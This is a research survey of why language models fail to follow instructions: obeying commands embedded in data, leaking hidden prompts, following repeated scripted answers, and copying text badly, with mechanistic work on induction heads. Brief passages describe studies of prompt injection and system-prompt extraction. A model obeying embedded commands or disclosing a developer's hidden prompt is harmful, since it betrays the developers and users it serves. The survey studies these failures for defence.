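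The team then used activation patching on a separate task, in which the model chose between a weather tool and a calculator. They changed the model's activity only along the direction that separated instructions from data. This never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it changed 82 to 98 percent of the choices at layers 18 to 22. The classifier could already detect the distinction at layers where changing the activity along that direction had little effect. The result comes from a controlled experiment on a small model, and the two prompts differed in the tool they required, not in whether the command was an instruction or data.

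In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In runs where a model obeyed a command that conflicted with its assigned role, they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs where it resisted. This did almost nothing in early layers, but at the most effective late layer it stopped the model from obeying in 77 to 92 percent of cases.

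In Qwen3-4B, replacing only the attention output of that layer worked in 21 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the full state. Most of the relevant information therefore came from earlier layers. This fits the distraction effect, since most of the heads Hung and colleagues selected were in the first or middle layers. These heads could bring in information about the command that later layers turn into an action, although neither team tested this sequence.

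The commands in the main experiment were in the user's message. When Wen and colleagues put them in retrieved documents instead, replacing the model's state with the average from runs that resisted stopped obedience in 43.3 percent of cases, and a random replacement of the same size worked equally well. The late-layer result may therefore not apply to a command inside a document that a user wants translated.

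### Repeating a hidden prompt

A model can also copy text because it obeys the wrong instruction, as when a user gets it to reveal a developer's hidden prompt. In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared three exact disclosures with three failed attempts. In the exact disclosures, 8 to 10 attention heads strongly linked each output token to the same token in the prompt, so their attention moved through the prompt in step with the copy. Induction heads also move through earlier text one token at a time, but they attend to the token after a match, and the study did not establish that these were induction heads. Liang and colleagues suggest removing the heads as a defence but did not test this.

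## Instructions set against a repeated pattern

Like an embedded command, earlier answers in a conversation can lead a model away from the user's instruction if they all break it. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models a simple instruction, filled the conversation with answers that broke it, and checked whether the next answer followed the instruction or the earlier answers.

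### The experiment

In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA", then asks a series of factual questions, such as the chemical symbol for oxygen. The researchers write the model's reply to each question, which is always "EU". The user never comments on these wrong answers. After N scripted turns, the user asks a new question and the model generates its own answer.

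N took twelve values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 and 50. The team ran 35 sets of questions at each value with greedy decoding, for a total of 420 trials per model and instruction. In five fixed-output conditions, the model was told to give the same words every time, and in eight task-based conditions, it was told to give a certain kind of response.

| Family | Instruction | Scripted answers | Also run in reverse? |
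|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | "USA" | "EU" | No |
| Fixed output | "I love being helpful" | "I hate being helpful" | Yes |
| Fixed output | "The earth is round" | "The earth is flat" | Yes |
| Task-based | Translate the question into Russian | French translations | Yes |
| Task-based | Use a casual style with emoji | Formal academic style | Yes |
| Task-based | Answer in JavaScript | Python code | Yes |
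| Task-based | Mention liking to be helpful | Mentions of disliking it | Yes |

The instruction-following rate is the share of trials in which the response followed the instruction rather than the scripted pattern. Fixed outputs had to match exactly. For the tasks, programs identified the language of a translation or piece of code, and another language model judged style and stated preferences.

### How soon models switch to the pattern

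On average, the 13 models followed the instruction in 27 percent of fixed-output trials and 43 percent of task-based trials. The table also shows the smallest N at which a model's rate was 50 percent or lower.

| Model | Fixed outputs: average | Fixed outputs: 50% or lower at | Tasks: average | Tasks: 50% or lower at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | N = 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | N = 50 | 57% | N = 16 |
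| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | N = 16 | 67% | N = 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | N = 8 | 62% | N = 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | N = 3 | 32% | N = 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | N = 2 | 54% | N = 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | N = 2 | 22% | N = 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10% | N = 1 | 57% | N = 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | N = 2 | 38% | N = 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | N = 2 | 42% | N = 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | N = 1 | 19% | N = 2 |
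| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | N = 1 | 4% | N = 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | N = 1 | 32% | N = 6 |

The averages depend on which values of N were tested. Half of the twelve values are 8 or lower, so short conversations make up half of each average. A model that always followed the instruction after up to three scripted turns, and never after more, would average 3/12, or 25 percent. On fixed outputs, four models scored 50 percent or lower after one scripted answer, and nine did after three.

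Llama 3.3 70B is the outlier, still following fixed-output instructions 95 percent of the time after 50 scripted answers. Without the two Llama models, the fixed-output average would be 15 percent instead of 27. The Llamas were also the only models that did worse on tasks than on fixed outputs. Camassa and Shiller suggest that Meta's training or the models' conversation format might explain these results, but they leave the question open.

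General capability was a weak predictor of performance. For fixed outputs, the team found no significant correlation with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, or with IFBench, a test of following instructions. For tasks, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, or about 30 percent of the variation between models, and narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 13 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Larger models did not clearly do better either. On fixed outputs, Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version, and Qwen3 scored close to zero at both sizes.

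The team compared OLMo after each of three training stages. After the first, in which the model learned from example responses, it averaged 4 percent in both families. Training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 11 percent for fixed outputs and 22 percent for tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers brought no further improvement. On fixed outputs, all three versions fell to zero by N = 16, so the second stage only delayed the switch to the pattern.

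### Instructions that fit a model's training

Models followed instructions more often when the requested statement matched what developers had trained them to say. On average, they followed the instruction to write "I love being helpful" 32 percent of the time and the instruction to write the opposite 18 percent of the time. When told to write a statement about the shape of the earth, they complied 33 percent of the time if it was true and 23 percent if it was false.

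Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, at 81 points. Across both pairs of statements, it followed 87 percent of the instructions that fitted its training and 6 percent of those that did not, so its overall average of 49 percent is far from both rates. The published averages imply a rate of about 60 percent for "USA" against "EU", where training should favour neither answer.

The gap is large partly because training favors the true statement, which supports the instruction when the user asks for "The earth is round" and the pattern when the user asks for "The earth is flat". As an illustration, suppose the instruction and the pattern each add 4 to the logit of their own answer, and training adds 2 to the logit of the true statement. The model would then follow the instruction 88 percent of the time in the first case and 12 percent in the second. A moderate preference can therefore produce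 a very large gap when the instruction and the pattern are nearly balanced.

The effect was less consistent when models had to work a stated preference into a longer answer. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to express a liking for helpfulness 48 points more often than the instruction to express dislike. For Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was 1 point, and Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often.

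### Reasoning before answering

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without a reasoning trace. In their table comparing the two modes, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average from 17 to 64 percent on fixed outputs and from 57 to 92 percent on tasks. Hermes 4 improved from 2 to 68 percent on fixed outputs and from 4 to 60 percent on tasks. The main table above gives 10 percent rather than 17 for GPT-5.2 on fixed outputs without reasoning. The paper does not explain the difference, but the gain is large with either figure.

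Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, found a similar advantage for reasoning models on instructions that conflict with habits from training, such as a request for ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks. On the English questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 54 and the ordinary version scored 40. Reasoning may therefore help against habits from training as well as patterns set by earlier answers in the conversation.

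A model sometimes reached the right conclusion in its reasoning but still gave the wrong answer. In one "USA" trial with eight scripted turns, Hermes 4 wrote in its trace that the earlier "EU" answers were mistakes, that it needed to correct them, and that the response should be "USA". It then answered "EU". Hermes 4 had stated the instruction correctly in its trace, so misunderstanding the instruction can't explain this answer. The paper gives this trace as an example and does not report how often such cases occur.

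### Does varied output protect the instruction?

Eleven of the 13 models did better on tasks than on fixed outputs. Tasks differ from fixed outputs in at least two ways. Most require the model to use the content of the question, and all have answers that vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller ran follow-up conditions on three models to separate the effects of these two properties.

In the classification condition, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities", while the scripted answers all said "economics". The task requires attention to the question but produces one-word answers. In the random-facts conditions, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about animals or geography, while the scripted answers covered the other topic. Those answers vary but are unrelated to the question.

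| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Average of the eight original tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, classification was only slightly better than fixed output, while random facts did at least as well as the original tasks. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety, rather than engagement with the question, keeps models following the instruction. Llama, however, did much worse on random facts than on either kind of short answer, so the conclusion rests on two models. The random facts were also longer than the labels, and separating length from variety would require a condition that repeated one long paragraph in every turn.

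Induction heads may explain the difference. In a chat, the same marker opens each of the assistant's turns, and "EU" followed every earlier one. When the model is about to answer again, induction heads would therefore raise the logit of "EU" for the first word. If the earlier answers were varied sentences, different words followed the marker, so no single word would get as much support. Camassa and Shiller likewise suggest that components that copy tokens dominate on short repeated answers, and that components that represent the task have more influence on varied text, but they did not measure either kind.

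### Has the instruction lapsed?

A model that follows the pattern may have inferred from the conversation that the instruction no longer applies, as a human assistant might, rather than failed to follow it. A user who asks for Russian, receives 43 French translations and keeps asking questions without complaint may have meant French all along, or may have changed their mind.

Hermes 4 reasoned this way in a trial with those numbers. It wrote in its trace that the instruction asked for Russian but the earlier answers were in French, so the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction. It then translated the question into French. In another trace, where the user had asked for "I hate being helpful", the model concluded from the scripted answers that its programming must prevent it from writing negative statements. This inference also came from the conversation, but it was about the model's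 own abilities instead of the user's wishes.

Other research supports the idea that later text can change how a model interprets an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs of words. For example, the model might be told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then have to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substituted word (here "letter") from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

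The researchers then put a single sentence between the instruction and the text to be completed. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made the ordinary word the more likely completion again. Without the instruction, the added sentences had little effect. A sentence using "letter" in its usual sense made the model less likely to call the mouse a "letter", so a tendency to repeat recent words doesn't explain all the results. One sentence can therefore weaken an instruction by giving evidence about what a word means. The experiment used one model and did not involve repeated answers.

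Camassa and Shiller tested something close to the idea that models follow the pattern only because the instruction appears to have lapsed. They added a hint to the "USA" instruction, saying that the user would script some of the assistant's answers, that the scripting would stop at some point, and that the model should always follow the instruction. If the idea is right, the hint should largely restore instruction-following. With the hint, instruction-following rose from 14 to 54 percent for Gemma 3 12B and from 8 to 35 percent for Gemma 3 27B. It rose by 4 to 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hint also repeats the instruction, so even these gains may not come from the information about the script.

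Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 100 to 52 percent with the hint. The researchers attribute this to noise, since they ran only 15 trials for each value of N. But a model that almost always follows an instruction would be very unlikely to fail about half of 15 trials by chance. The hint describes the pattern of scripted answers as well as the target, and Llama may have treated that description as a request for those answers.

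Several other results are hard to explain by supposing that the models thought the instruction no longer applied. Four models followed it at most 50 percent of the time after only one scripted answer, and one answer is weak evidence that a user has changed their mind. If the instruction to say "USA" no longer applied, a helpful assistant would be more likely to answer the question than to say "EU". Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to infer what the user now wants, yet it greatly increased instruction-following. This explanation is more convincing for French translations, which a user might want, than for a meaningless "EU".

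Distance from the instruction is another possible explanation, since a larger N puts more text between the instruction and the final question. In a separate test, Camassa and Shiller described both the instruction and the pattern just before the last question and asked models which they would follow. On fixed outputs, the average rate hardly changed, although GPT-5.2 rose from 10 to 33 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41 to 14 percent. This suggests that distance is not the main cause, but the test also put the model's prediction into the context. Models predicted that they would follow the instruction only 14 percent of the time, and a prediction of "EU" could make "EU" more likely. Llama 3.3 also predicted that it would follow the instruction 14 percent of the time, but it did so 93 percent of the time.

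### Continuing earlier mistakes

Models also continue a pattern of errors, even though no user would want them to. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The team replaced some earlier totals in the conversation with wrong ones. The more wrong totals they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

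Each addition was judged by the total before it, so one wrong total did not automatically make the next one wrong. Wrong totals don't suggest that the user has stopped wanting correct sums. They also differ from turn to turn, so a component that copies one repeated token would not produce the new errors. The models seem to have continued a tendency to make mistakes. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that conversation length has a separate effect. Larger models were no less affected by the inserted errors, but recent reasoning models were not affected.

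Models also continue patterns in their own earlier answers. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model playing a controller under a very detailed prompt answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility. When the researchers replaced its earlier answers with the real controller's transmissions, it produced the handoff correctly. Under simpler prompts, results were indistinguishable with either history, so the way developers write an instruction can affect how much earlier answers matter.

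*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports the same tendency in 18 models that answered questions about videos over several turns. The models abandoned a wrong answer 61.5 percent of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5 percent after giving it in four or more consecutive turns. Harder questions probably produce longer runs of wrong answers, so repetition may explain only part of this decline.

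### Breaking an A, B, A, B sequence

In Pattern Match Suppression (2023), a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the prompt contains an instruction to write six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly. The prompt then gives "A, B, A, B, A," and the correct next symbol is A. Because the instruction itself requires the alternation, the repeated pattern is no evidence that the user has dropped the request for an unexpected ending.

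The task also works against induction heads, which would promote B because it followed each earlier A. McKenzie and colleagues noted this connection but did not examine the heads. They scored each model by whether it gave A or B the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Nearly all the larger models scored zero, continuing the pattern every time. The exceptions were two versions of GPT-4 and a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated responses. Most of the other models had only learned to continue text, so their failures may reflect a general weakness at following instructions. McKenzie and colleagues also acknowledged that the word "unexpectedly" is vague, although people who checked a sample agreed with all the intended answers.

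Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the task with different prompts.

| Prompt | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| With a randomly chosen solved example | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24.4% |
| With one fixed solved example | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| With the fixed example and its reasoning | 87.1% | 42.0% | 52.2% |

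The last two rows use the same example, so they are the best test of reasoning. The 540-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.2 to 52.2 percent when the example included the steps that led to its answer. The scoring also changed, because the models had to write an answer instead of choosing between two, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gain. The smallest of these three models did best with reasoning, so a lack of size alone did not hold the larger ones back.

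Newer models show a similar benefit from reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine Inverse Scaling Prize tasks while varying how long they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on Pattern Match Suppression as it reasoned for longer, and none of the three models did worse, although longer reasoning reduced accuracy on other tasks in the study.

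### From repeated answers to source texts

These experiments test whether a model continues a pattern, usually in its own past behaviour, not whether it copies a source text that a user has asked it to transform. A source text usually appears once, in the user's message, whereas the scripted answers appear up to 50 times under the assistant's name. Models also copy answers from worked examples in a prompt, so the effect doesn't require the assistant's name, though the name may strengthen it.

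Many of the failures don't involve copied wording either. A model that translates a new question into French after a series of French translations follows a pattern of behaviour but writes a new sentence. Only the fixed outputs and the one-word classifications repeat the earlier words exactly. The closest equivalent to copying a source would be returning the English question untranslated. The scoring program would have classed that answer as neither Russian nor French, so the instruction-following rates don't show whether it happened.

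None of these studies examined a model's internals, so the role of induction heads in the results is untested. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B have public weights, so researchers could switch off their induction heads and repeat the experiment. If token copying explains the fixed-output failures, "EU" should become much rarer, while the unwanted French translations should decline less.

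## The reverse failure: models told to copy exactly that change the text

Language models often make mistakes when told to copy text exactly. Some replace an odd word with a likelier one, lose their place in a repetitive string, or copy past the point where they should stop. If models had a general bias towards repeating their input, exact copying would be the easiest instruction to follow. Such a bias would explain why they copy too far, but it would make them less likely to replace words.

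### Correcting a sentence that should stay wrong

Two winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which also included the Prompt Injection task, test whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with wording it has learned to expect. In Resisting Correction, the user asks the model to repeat each input and gives a few solved examples. The last input contains a small flaw, such as a typo or a changed word in a famous quotation. The published example is a sentence about how larger models "will follow prios over directions". The prompt also supplies the start of the copy, up to "will follow", and the model passes if it gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors".

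McKenzie and colleagues found that small models typically repeated the flawed word, while larger ones corrected it more often. Copying accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series that developers had trained further on human preferences. It partly recovered in the largest models of several series, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model copied more accurately than its smallest.

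The instruction, the solved examples and the half-finished copy all favoured "prios", and induction heads would have promoted it too. But larger models do not necessarily copy more weakly. Suppose copying adds 5 to the logit of "prios" in two models, while knowledge of spelling adds 3 to the logit of "priors" in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one. The probability of the faithful copy, out of these two words, falls from 88 to 27 percent, although copying is as strong as before. (These numbers are illustrative.)

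Memo Trap tests whether a model can give a familiar phrase a new ending. In one example, the user asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and the model can choose "heavy" or "fonder". In most model series, accuracy fell steadily as size increased. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

"Fonder" isn't in the prompt, so a model that chooses it is reciting from memory. "Heavy" is in the prompt, so a bias towards copying the context would have helped. The same is true of Redefine, another winning task, in which the user redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In every series, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest.

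### A description that fits only one of the tasks

McKenzie and colleagues group these tasks with Prompt Injection under the label "strong prior". Gema and colleagues, who tested newer models on the tasks, describe the category as "a preference for verbatim repetition over instruction following". They leave out the original condition that the repeated text is memorized, so their description could refer either to reciting text from memory or to copying it from the context.

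The description fits Memo Trap, where the model repeats a quotation word for word against the instruction, but not Resisting Correction, where the model is told to repeat the text word for word and fails by changing it. A reader who relied on the description could mistake Resisting Correction for evidence of a copying bias, when it is evidence against one. Even the original wording fits Resisting Correction only loosely, because a model can correct "prios" from a general knowledge of English without having memorized the sentence.

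On Resisting Correction, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini all did better as they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, and reasoning for longer made no further difference. The models chose their answers from the options provided, so the results don't show whether they would have written the right continuation on their own.

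### Restoring scrambled words

Models that read text from images make similar corrections. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5 percent of the characters in 500 English documents, rendered the pages as clear images, and asked models to extract all the text. In one version they scrambled the inner letters of some words, so "standard" became "sdanartd". In another they replaced words with random letters, such as "xkpmewqi".

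Gemini 3 Flash never restored a scrambled word to its original spelling, and neither did two traditional text-recognition programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash restored 1.7 percent, Qwen3.5-4B 27 percent, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialized in reading documents, 59 percent. The prompt did not include an instruction to leave mistakes alone, so the corrections may have been a form of helpfulness. Gemini 3 Flash's result shows that a capable language model need not make them.

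Random letters caused fewer errors than scrambled words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, scrambling raised the word error rate by 3.3 percentage points and random letters raised it by 1.3. Part of this gap comes from the design, because scrambling altered 7.3 percent of the words and random replacement only 4.1 percent. Per altered word, the increases are about 0.45 and 0.32 errors, a smaller difference. (Both figures include extra errors in words that the researchers had not altered.)

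Lee and colleagues also examined Qwen3-VL-4B's internal activity and found that the model restored a word only when its representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. When the two representations differed enough, the model transcribed the letters faithfully. This fits the account in Resisting Correction, since a model is more likely to change a word when a familiar alternative is readily available.

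### Losing the place in a repetitive string

Strings made from only two distinct symbols are difficult to copy for a different reason. Wen and colleagues, who ran the repeated-block test described earlier, also had five models copy two-symbol strings that were 128 to 4,095 symbols long. They generated these strings in two ways.

The first method starts with one random symbol. In each round, it writes the current string, a new random symbol, and the current string again. Starting from 0, the string might grow to 010, then 0100010, then 010001010100010. Long passages therefore occur many times, sometimes followed by different symbols. The second method draws each symbol independently, with a 95 percent chance of "a" and a 5 percent chance of "b". The probability that ten symbols in a row are all "a" is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A model that finds its place by matching the last ten symbols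 would often find many equally good matches.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy dropped as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 percent. The models also made errors on a more practical task, converting lists of 200 to 500 repeating measurements into Python code. The researchers set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so those three models might do better with more reasoning.

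Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to the way models represent position. In a copy of a 100-symbol string, each source symbol lies about 100 positions behind its copy, and in a copy of a 1,000-symbol string, about 1,000. RoPE, the method most current models use to represent token order, makes it easier to look back a fixed distance than one that depends on the input. During training, models therefore learn to rely partly on matching nearby symbols. The team proved that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can nevertheless copy by position.

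Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row and a column, and starts a new row at each line break. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, each symbol and its copy are in nearly the same column, however long the string is. The team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with each method and fine-tuned them on strings of up to about 1,000 symbols, each an uneven mixture of two symbols. The table shows the share of strings copied exactly.

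| String length | Uneven mixture, RoPE | Uneven mixture, 2D-RoPE | Repeated passages, RoPE | Repeated passages, 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% | 21.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% | 8.7% | 98.1% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 92.6% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% | 0% | 87.3% |

The two models scored about the same on common-sense questions. The method loses most of its advantage when no line break separates the source from the copy, but the team also built a version that learns where rows begin.

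### Random text compared with repeated text

Strings of two symbols are both repetitive and unlike ordinary writing. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these two properties in *Copying Under Repetition* by having frontier models copy random strings of lower-case letters, strings made of long runs of one letter, and strings of a single repeated letter. The models copied the random strings almost perfectly but often wrote too much or too little for the repetitive ones. Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when told to copy 300 b's.

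A model can copy random letters well even though knowledge of language does not help predict them. Random letters make it easy for the model to keep its place in the string. Five letters can form 26⁵, or almost 12 million, sequences, so the last five letters nearly always identify a single point in a string of 1,000. With a two-symbol alphabet, ten symbols can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so the last ten often appear at more than one point in a string of that length.

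When the text to copy is a single repeated letter, such as "b", a model that loses its place still writes the correct letter, so the only difficulty is stopping at the right point. Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers cannot do this when they calculate with limited precision. Each repeated token adds the same amount to a running sum, and rounding eventually stops the sum from changing. After that, another "b" doesn't affect the prediction, so a model that correctly writes the 300th will also write a 301st, even if the input has only 300. The proof does not cover RoPE, but small RoPE models that the team trained also failed on long runs.

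The team then built small models that record how far each token is from the start of its string. They record this distance as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The 12th token has remainders 2, 5, 1 and 12, and the next token with the same four is the 5,017th, because 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. After training on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the models copied at least 98 percent of strings exactly, on average, at lengths up to 5,000. Just beyond 5,005, accuracy collapsed on all but the single-letter strings. This is strong evidence that the models had learned to copy by position. (In these tests, the program supplied the correct earlier letters at every step, so one mistake could not cause another.)

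### Exact copies from contracts, papers and code

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested exact copying on more realistic material. The models had to extract clauses from contracts into a structured format, quote evidence from scientific articles, explain and then reproduce pieces of code, and copy randomly generated security keys. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the target exactly. The first two columns are averages for three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B). CopyGen is the team's fix.

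| Material | Small models | Small models with CopyGen | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 56.0% |
| Scientific articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 77.2% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Random keys | 54.5% | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro copied the random keys better than anything else, which agrees with the results of Guo and colleagues. The low scores for contracts probably come more from trouble finding the right clause boundaries and format than from trouble copying the words. Fine-tuning the small models on examples of each task raised their average contract score from 14 to 95 percent.

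Zhang and colleagues describe two main kinds of error. In the first, a model replaces a token in the middle of a passage, such as writing "p" for "P" in a key. In the second, it keeps copying the source past the end of the requested passage. To study these errors, the team subtracted the highest logit of any other token from the logit of the source's next token. The difference was usually large and positive for correctly copied tokens. It was slightly negative where a model replaced a token, and slightly positive where it copied too far.

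CopyGen intervenes in these close decisions without changing the base model's weights. When at least the last five output tokens match the source, a small network determines whether to start copying, and another proposes how many tokens to copy. The base model then scores each proposed token. A third network raises or lowers the score difference by up to 8, and the program accepts tokens as long as the adjusted difference is positive.

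CopyGen raised the average by 18.4 points. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on nine reworded or reformatted prompts, the gain was 13 points, from 56.1 to 69.1 percent, so the improvement does not depend entirely on the original wording.

A constant push towards the source helped much less than the learned adjustment, which suggests that the models don't simply copy too little. Adding 1 to every score difference raised Qwen3-8B's average on the contracts, articles and code from 58.0 to 59.5 percent, while the learned adjustment raised it to 72.9 percent. The constant was small compared with the maximum adjustment of 8, but a larger one would also have made the model copy past the right stopping point more often. A rule that always copied the longest matching passage averaged only 26 percent across all four kinds of material.

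### Is copying the default?

Models that score low on exact copying may still have a strong tendency to copy. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that small errors add up over a long output. A model that copies each token correctly with a probability of 0.999 reproduces 1,000 tokens without an error about 37 percent of the time, and 4,000 tokens about 2 percent of the time. Such a model could fail most tests of exact copying and still return a document almost unchanged when a user asks for a summary.

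Resisting Correction is better evidence against a general copying bias, because it tests a single word and everything in the prompt favours copying. A model that copied by default and changed text only when instructed should leave the typo in place. The paper on data transcription suggests that instruction tuning may also work against exact copying, since it rewards concise and helpful answers. That would fit the steeper decline in the models trained on human preferences, but the paper does not test this.

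Copying and ordinary prediction could still together produce an untranslated sentence, even if neither would do so alone. In ordinary prose, the source's next word is both available to copy and a likely continuation of the words before it. Suppose, for illustration, that copying adds 5 to that word's logit, its fit with the preceding words adds 2, and the translation task adds 6 to the logit of the correct translation. The model then copies with a probability of 73 percent. Without the 2 points for fit, the probability falls to 27 percent.

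Researchers could test this by adding typos to documents, asking a model to translate them, and checking any sentences that come back untranslated. If the typos are still there, copying was strong enough to override the model's knowledge of spelling. If the model has corrected them, ordinary prediction helped produce the text.

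## Separate attention heads for copying words and carrying meaning

A model has to look back at the source whether it is copying a sentence or translating it. Copying requires the exact next token, while translating requires the meaning of the next word and the language to express it in. Experiments on models with up to about 12 billion parameters suggest that largely different attention heads do these two jobs. If so, a sentence could come back untranslated because the heads that copy tokens affected the output more than the heads that carry meaning.

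### What the first induction-head studies left unexplained

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in a two-layer model in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues extended the work in 2022. According to Barez and colleagues, the heads emerge abruptly during training, just as the model gets sharply better at learning from its prompt. Ablation showed that in models built only from attention heads, this ability depends on induction heads. Larger models also contain feed-forward layers, and their copying mechanism is more complex.

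Copying one token at a time can't easily produce a translation. A model might split "pommes de terre" into four tokens and "potatoes" into two, so the tokens don't line up. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for a second kind of induction head that carries the meaning of a whole word. They call the first kind token induction heads and the second kind concept induction heads.

The idea of separate heads comes from research on reading. People can sound a word out or recognize it whole, and a brain injury can destroy one ability but not the other. One patient read "canary" as "parrot", keeping roughly the right meaning but losing the spelling. A language model without its token induction heads might make the same kind of mistake.

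### How to find each kind of head

The team found both kinds of head with activation patching, moving one head's output from an intact prompt into a corrupted one with nothing to copy. The intact prompt contained some random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"). The same random tokens appeared again after a line break, so the model could predict "windowpane" next. The team took the head's output at the last of these repeated tokens.

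A head that carries only the next token would now help the model predict "window", but it would provide no information about "p". A head that carries the whole word should help with both. To find concept heads, the team therefore supplied "window" and measured how much the insertion had raised the probability of "p". The concept copying score of a head h is

C(h) = average over words of [P(c₂ with h inserted) − P(c₂ without it)]

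where c₂ is the second token of the word, and both probabilities come from the corrupted prompt. If the insertion raises the probability of "p" from 1 to 3 percent, "windowpane" contributes 0.02 to the average. The researchers used 1,024 names and other terms.

To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one, r₁:

T(h) = average over random sequences of [P(r₁ with h inserted) − P(r₁ without it)]

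A high concept score might only mean that a head carries several tokens at once, whether or not they form a word. The team checked this by measuring how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the heads seem to carry mostly meaningful units.

The two scores identified mostly different heads. They were uncorrelated in one of the four models and negatively correlated in the other three. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", by which point the model has read the whole word. A few heads attended to both places. In OLMo-2-7b, some concept heads had been token heads earlier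 in training.

Each head has only a small effect. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point and roughly ten times the next highest score. Testing heads one at a time can also miss some of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better small models predict random tokens the second time they appear. Five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8 percent of the improvement, and most of the rest came from heads that did almost nothing on their own. Removing heads in groups is therefore a better test of what they do.

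### What a model loses without each kind

Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads in each model by each score and ablated the top ones. They then gave each model a list of ten words, followed by a second list with the first nine answers filled in, and the model had to supply the tenth. In some lists the answers were English translations, synonyms or antonyms. In others they were the same words, the same words in capitals, or exact repeats of meaningless tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

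| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy meaningless tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Put words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Translate into English | Little change | Large drop |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

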